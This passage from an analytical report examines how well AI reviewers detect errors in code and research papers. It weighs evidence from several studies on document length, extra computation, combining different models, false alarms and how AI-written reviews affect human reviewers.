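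Zubeldia and colleagues also looked for something like satisfaction of search. Each copy of a paper had four planted errors, some subtle and some blatant. Reviewers caught an error 50% of the time when the worst of the other three was clear and 45% of the time when it was blatant, a difference that could be due to chance. Because every copy had four errors, the test can't show whether reviewers would have done better with only one.

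None of these tests varied length. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded papers of more than 20 pages to save money, and note that their results don't cover longer manuscripts.

### Tests that did vary length

The experiments that varied length used older models. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on software design documents of up to 7,000 characters that contained errors. Both models did reasonably well up to about 5,000 characters, which is only two or three pages, but found far fewer errors in longer documents. Current models can handle much longer documents.

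*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) includes a test that varied the length of an answer and the position of an error. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o generally became less accurate as answers got longer, and did worst when the error was in the middle. A model trained only to score answers was less sensitive to length.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same weakness in financial documents. Models found errors most often in the last third, less often in the first third, and least often in the middle. This doesn't necessarily mean that models do worse on longer documents, because every document has a middle third. But they would do worse if they were better only on the first and last few pages, because those pages make up a smaller share of a longer document.

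The experiments that isolate length tested old models, while the evidence on recent models comes from real changes that differ in more than length. Having recent models review short and long versions of the same work, with the same errors planted in each, would show whether length itself affects detection. At CRBugBench's prices, this would cost a few dollars per review.

### Buying more machine review

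With AI review, a team can increase its review budget in proportion to the length of the work. If it costs $3 to check 200 lines, the team can spend $30 on 2,000 lines, which is still much cheaper than ten hours of a programmer's time. In the random-search model, a proportional budget keeps the detection rate constant. This is quite a strong argument that AI review can solve the reading part of the problem.

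It is less clear that a team can reach a high detection rate by using more computation on each review. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to add computation. The table averages their results for bugs that people caught before and after the merge.

| What they changed | Model | Bugs caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, from low to maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% to 57% | 23 times as much |
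| Asked for a more comprehensive list | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% to 64% | 1.1 times |
| Asked for a more comprehensive list | Claude Opus 5 | 72% to 71% | 1.1 times |
| Merged five independent reviews | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% to 62% | 5.5 times |
| Let sub-agents investigate different questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% to 58% | 3.6 times |

Under the random-search formula, a reviewer that catches 36% at the low setting would catch practically everything with 23 times as much searching. The actual increase, to 57%, is what the formula predicts for only about 1.9 times as much. The model presumably can't recognize many of the remaining bugs, however long it searches. These figures are averages over changes of all sizes, so they don't show whether extra computation helps more with large changes.

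AI reviewers can find more errors in a long document when they check it in parts. Nguyen and colleagues compared a single reading of a whole paper with a system that checks one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. With GPT-5.5, the single reading found 59.8% of the planted errors and the passage-by-passage system found 71.6%. The improvement was largest for false claims and flawed experiments. For small changes to equations, which a reader can often spot without the rest of the paper, the detection rate rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. Some of the gain may come from writing more comments. But the system also does more checking as documents get longer, because each passage gets its own check, and the summary can help the reviewer notice contradictions between distant parts.

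Better information may also help AI reviewers find errors. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave AI reviewers the work log of the coding agent that had written a change. In one log, the agent assumed that its new code would still respect users' custom settings. The reviewer tested this and found that it didn't. On average, though, the full log raised the share of known problems that reviewers found from 23.0% to only 25.9%. A version that linked the agent's claims to the evidence for them raised it to 30.4%. A model identified the known problems by comparing each change with a reference solution, and some may have been matters of taste, so these rates may differ from the share of actual bugs that reviewers found.

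### Shared blind spots

Different reviewers can also check the same work, and the pooled results in the tests on papers make this look very promising. As with human reviewers, though, they miss some of the same errors, which reduces the benefit. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found that repeating the same model didn't uncover more errors. Almost all the gain came from combining different systems.

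*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

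Reviewing work a second time in the same conversation seems to make error detection worse. In Song (2026), *Cross-Context Review*, a model that reviewed its own work twice in the session that produced it found 22.7% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for a single review. A review in a fresh session scored significantly higher on F1 than the double review, but not significantly higher than a single review in the original session.

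Yang and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. Three merged reviews by different models caught about 60% of the bugs, compared with about 61% for three by GPT-5.6 Sol. This result probably differs from Litvak's because the merged reviews still had to include the bug in their top five findings, while Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it anywhere. Litvak's systems wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but somebody would still have to sort through them to benefit from the 93% detection rate.

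All five models that Kumar and colleagues tested missed the bugs in 19 of the 150 changes. That result is more useful than their conclusion that combining models makes reviews worse, because the numbers behind the conclusion can't be right as described. They show a lower detection rate for two models' combined findings than for one of those models alone, but adding findings can't remove bugs that the first model found.

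### False alarms and human time

If a person has to check every comment an AI reviewer makes, their time still limits how many errors they can confirm. Suppose the AI finds 72% of errors, half of its comments are false alarms, and each comment takes four minutes to check. A 200-line change with 10 errors produces about 14 comments, which take just under an hour to check. A 2,000-line change with 100 errors produces 144 comments, which take almost ten hours. In one hour, the person can check 15 of those comments and confirm seven or eight real errors, or about 8% of the errors in the change, even though the AI found 72%.

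Good ranking reduces this problem. In CRBugBench, 89% of the known bugs that agents found were among their top three findings. But each task had only one known bug, so the result doesn't show how well agents would rank a hundred bugs. A team can also let the author's agent respond to the comments without a person. This removes the bottleneck, but then no independent reviewer checks whether the agent fixed real errors or made unnecessary changes.

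Estimates of how many comments are false alarms vary widely. Song counted about three false findings and 1.4 true ones per review in a fresh session, but treated any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it pointed out a genuine mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues had judges assess each comment on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of comments were clearly false, though this excludes doubtful cases. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these comments were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

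Users complain about false alarms too. Nguyen and colleagues made their system public and collected 690 votes on its comments, of which 407 were positive. False alarms were the most common reason for a negative vote, followed by correct points that the author dismissed and trivial complaints. Each review contained about 20 comments, and users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes may not be representative.

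An AI system can filter the errors it suggests before a person sees them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one component split a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller parts and proposed errors in each. Another component checked every proposal separately, and the system rejected the solution if at least one serious error remained. Experts would have 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than if the system took repeated votes on the whole solution, with both methods allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. Adding more votes on the whole solution eventually stopped helping.

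Such a filter could still reject more correct solutions as they get longer. Suppose it wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. A correct solution with 5 false alarms would have a 5% chance of being rejected, but one ten times as long, with 50 false alarms, would have a 39% chance. To keep that chance at 5%, the filter could wrongly confirm only about 0.1% of false alarms, and being that strict would probably make it miss more real errors.

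### Machine reviews as an aid to people

People could instead read an AI review and then look for whatever it missed. The estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench assumes that people who read the agent's review first would still find every bug they found without it. The experiment with machine-written first reviews mentioned earlier suggests that they might miss some of these bugs.

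In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs of 75 to 528 lines with planted problems. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review written by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In a third condition, they received a review that listed every planted problem, and the researchers told them an AI had written it.

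| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review they received | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Problems of any kind in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that all developers together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from the ChatGPT review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They found hardly any planted problems that ChatGPT had missed. They also tended to comment on the same lines as the AI, while developers working alone commented on a wider range. Neither kind of AI review saved a significant amount of time, because developers had to read the comments and check them against the code.

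GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would give developers a much better starting point. The perfect review shows that people usually keep correct comments, so a better AI reviewer should raise the final detection rate. But if people rarely look beyond its comments, the combined rate would be close to the AI's own 72% rather than 82%. The loss might be greater in a long change, which has more code outside the places the AI pointed to. The experiment didn't compare long programs with short ones, so this is a guess. It also conflicts somewhat with the earlier experiment, in which a comment about one bug didn't significantly distract developers from others. A full review, though, is a stronger hint about where to look.

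Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. This would keep their judgment independent but would not shorten their first reading. Developers may also dislike it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish software company, developers generally preferred to have the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.
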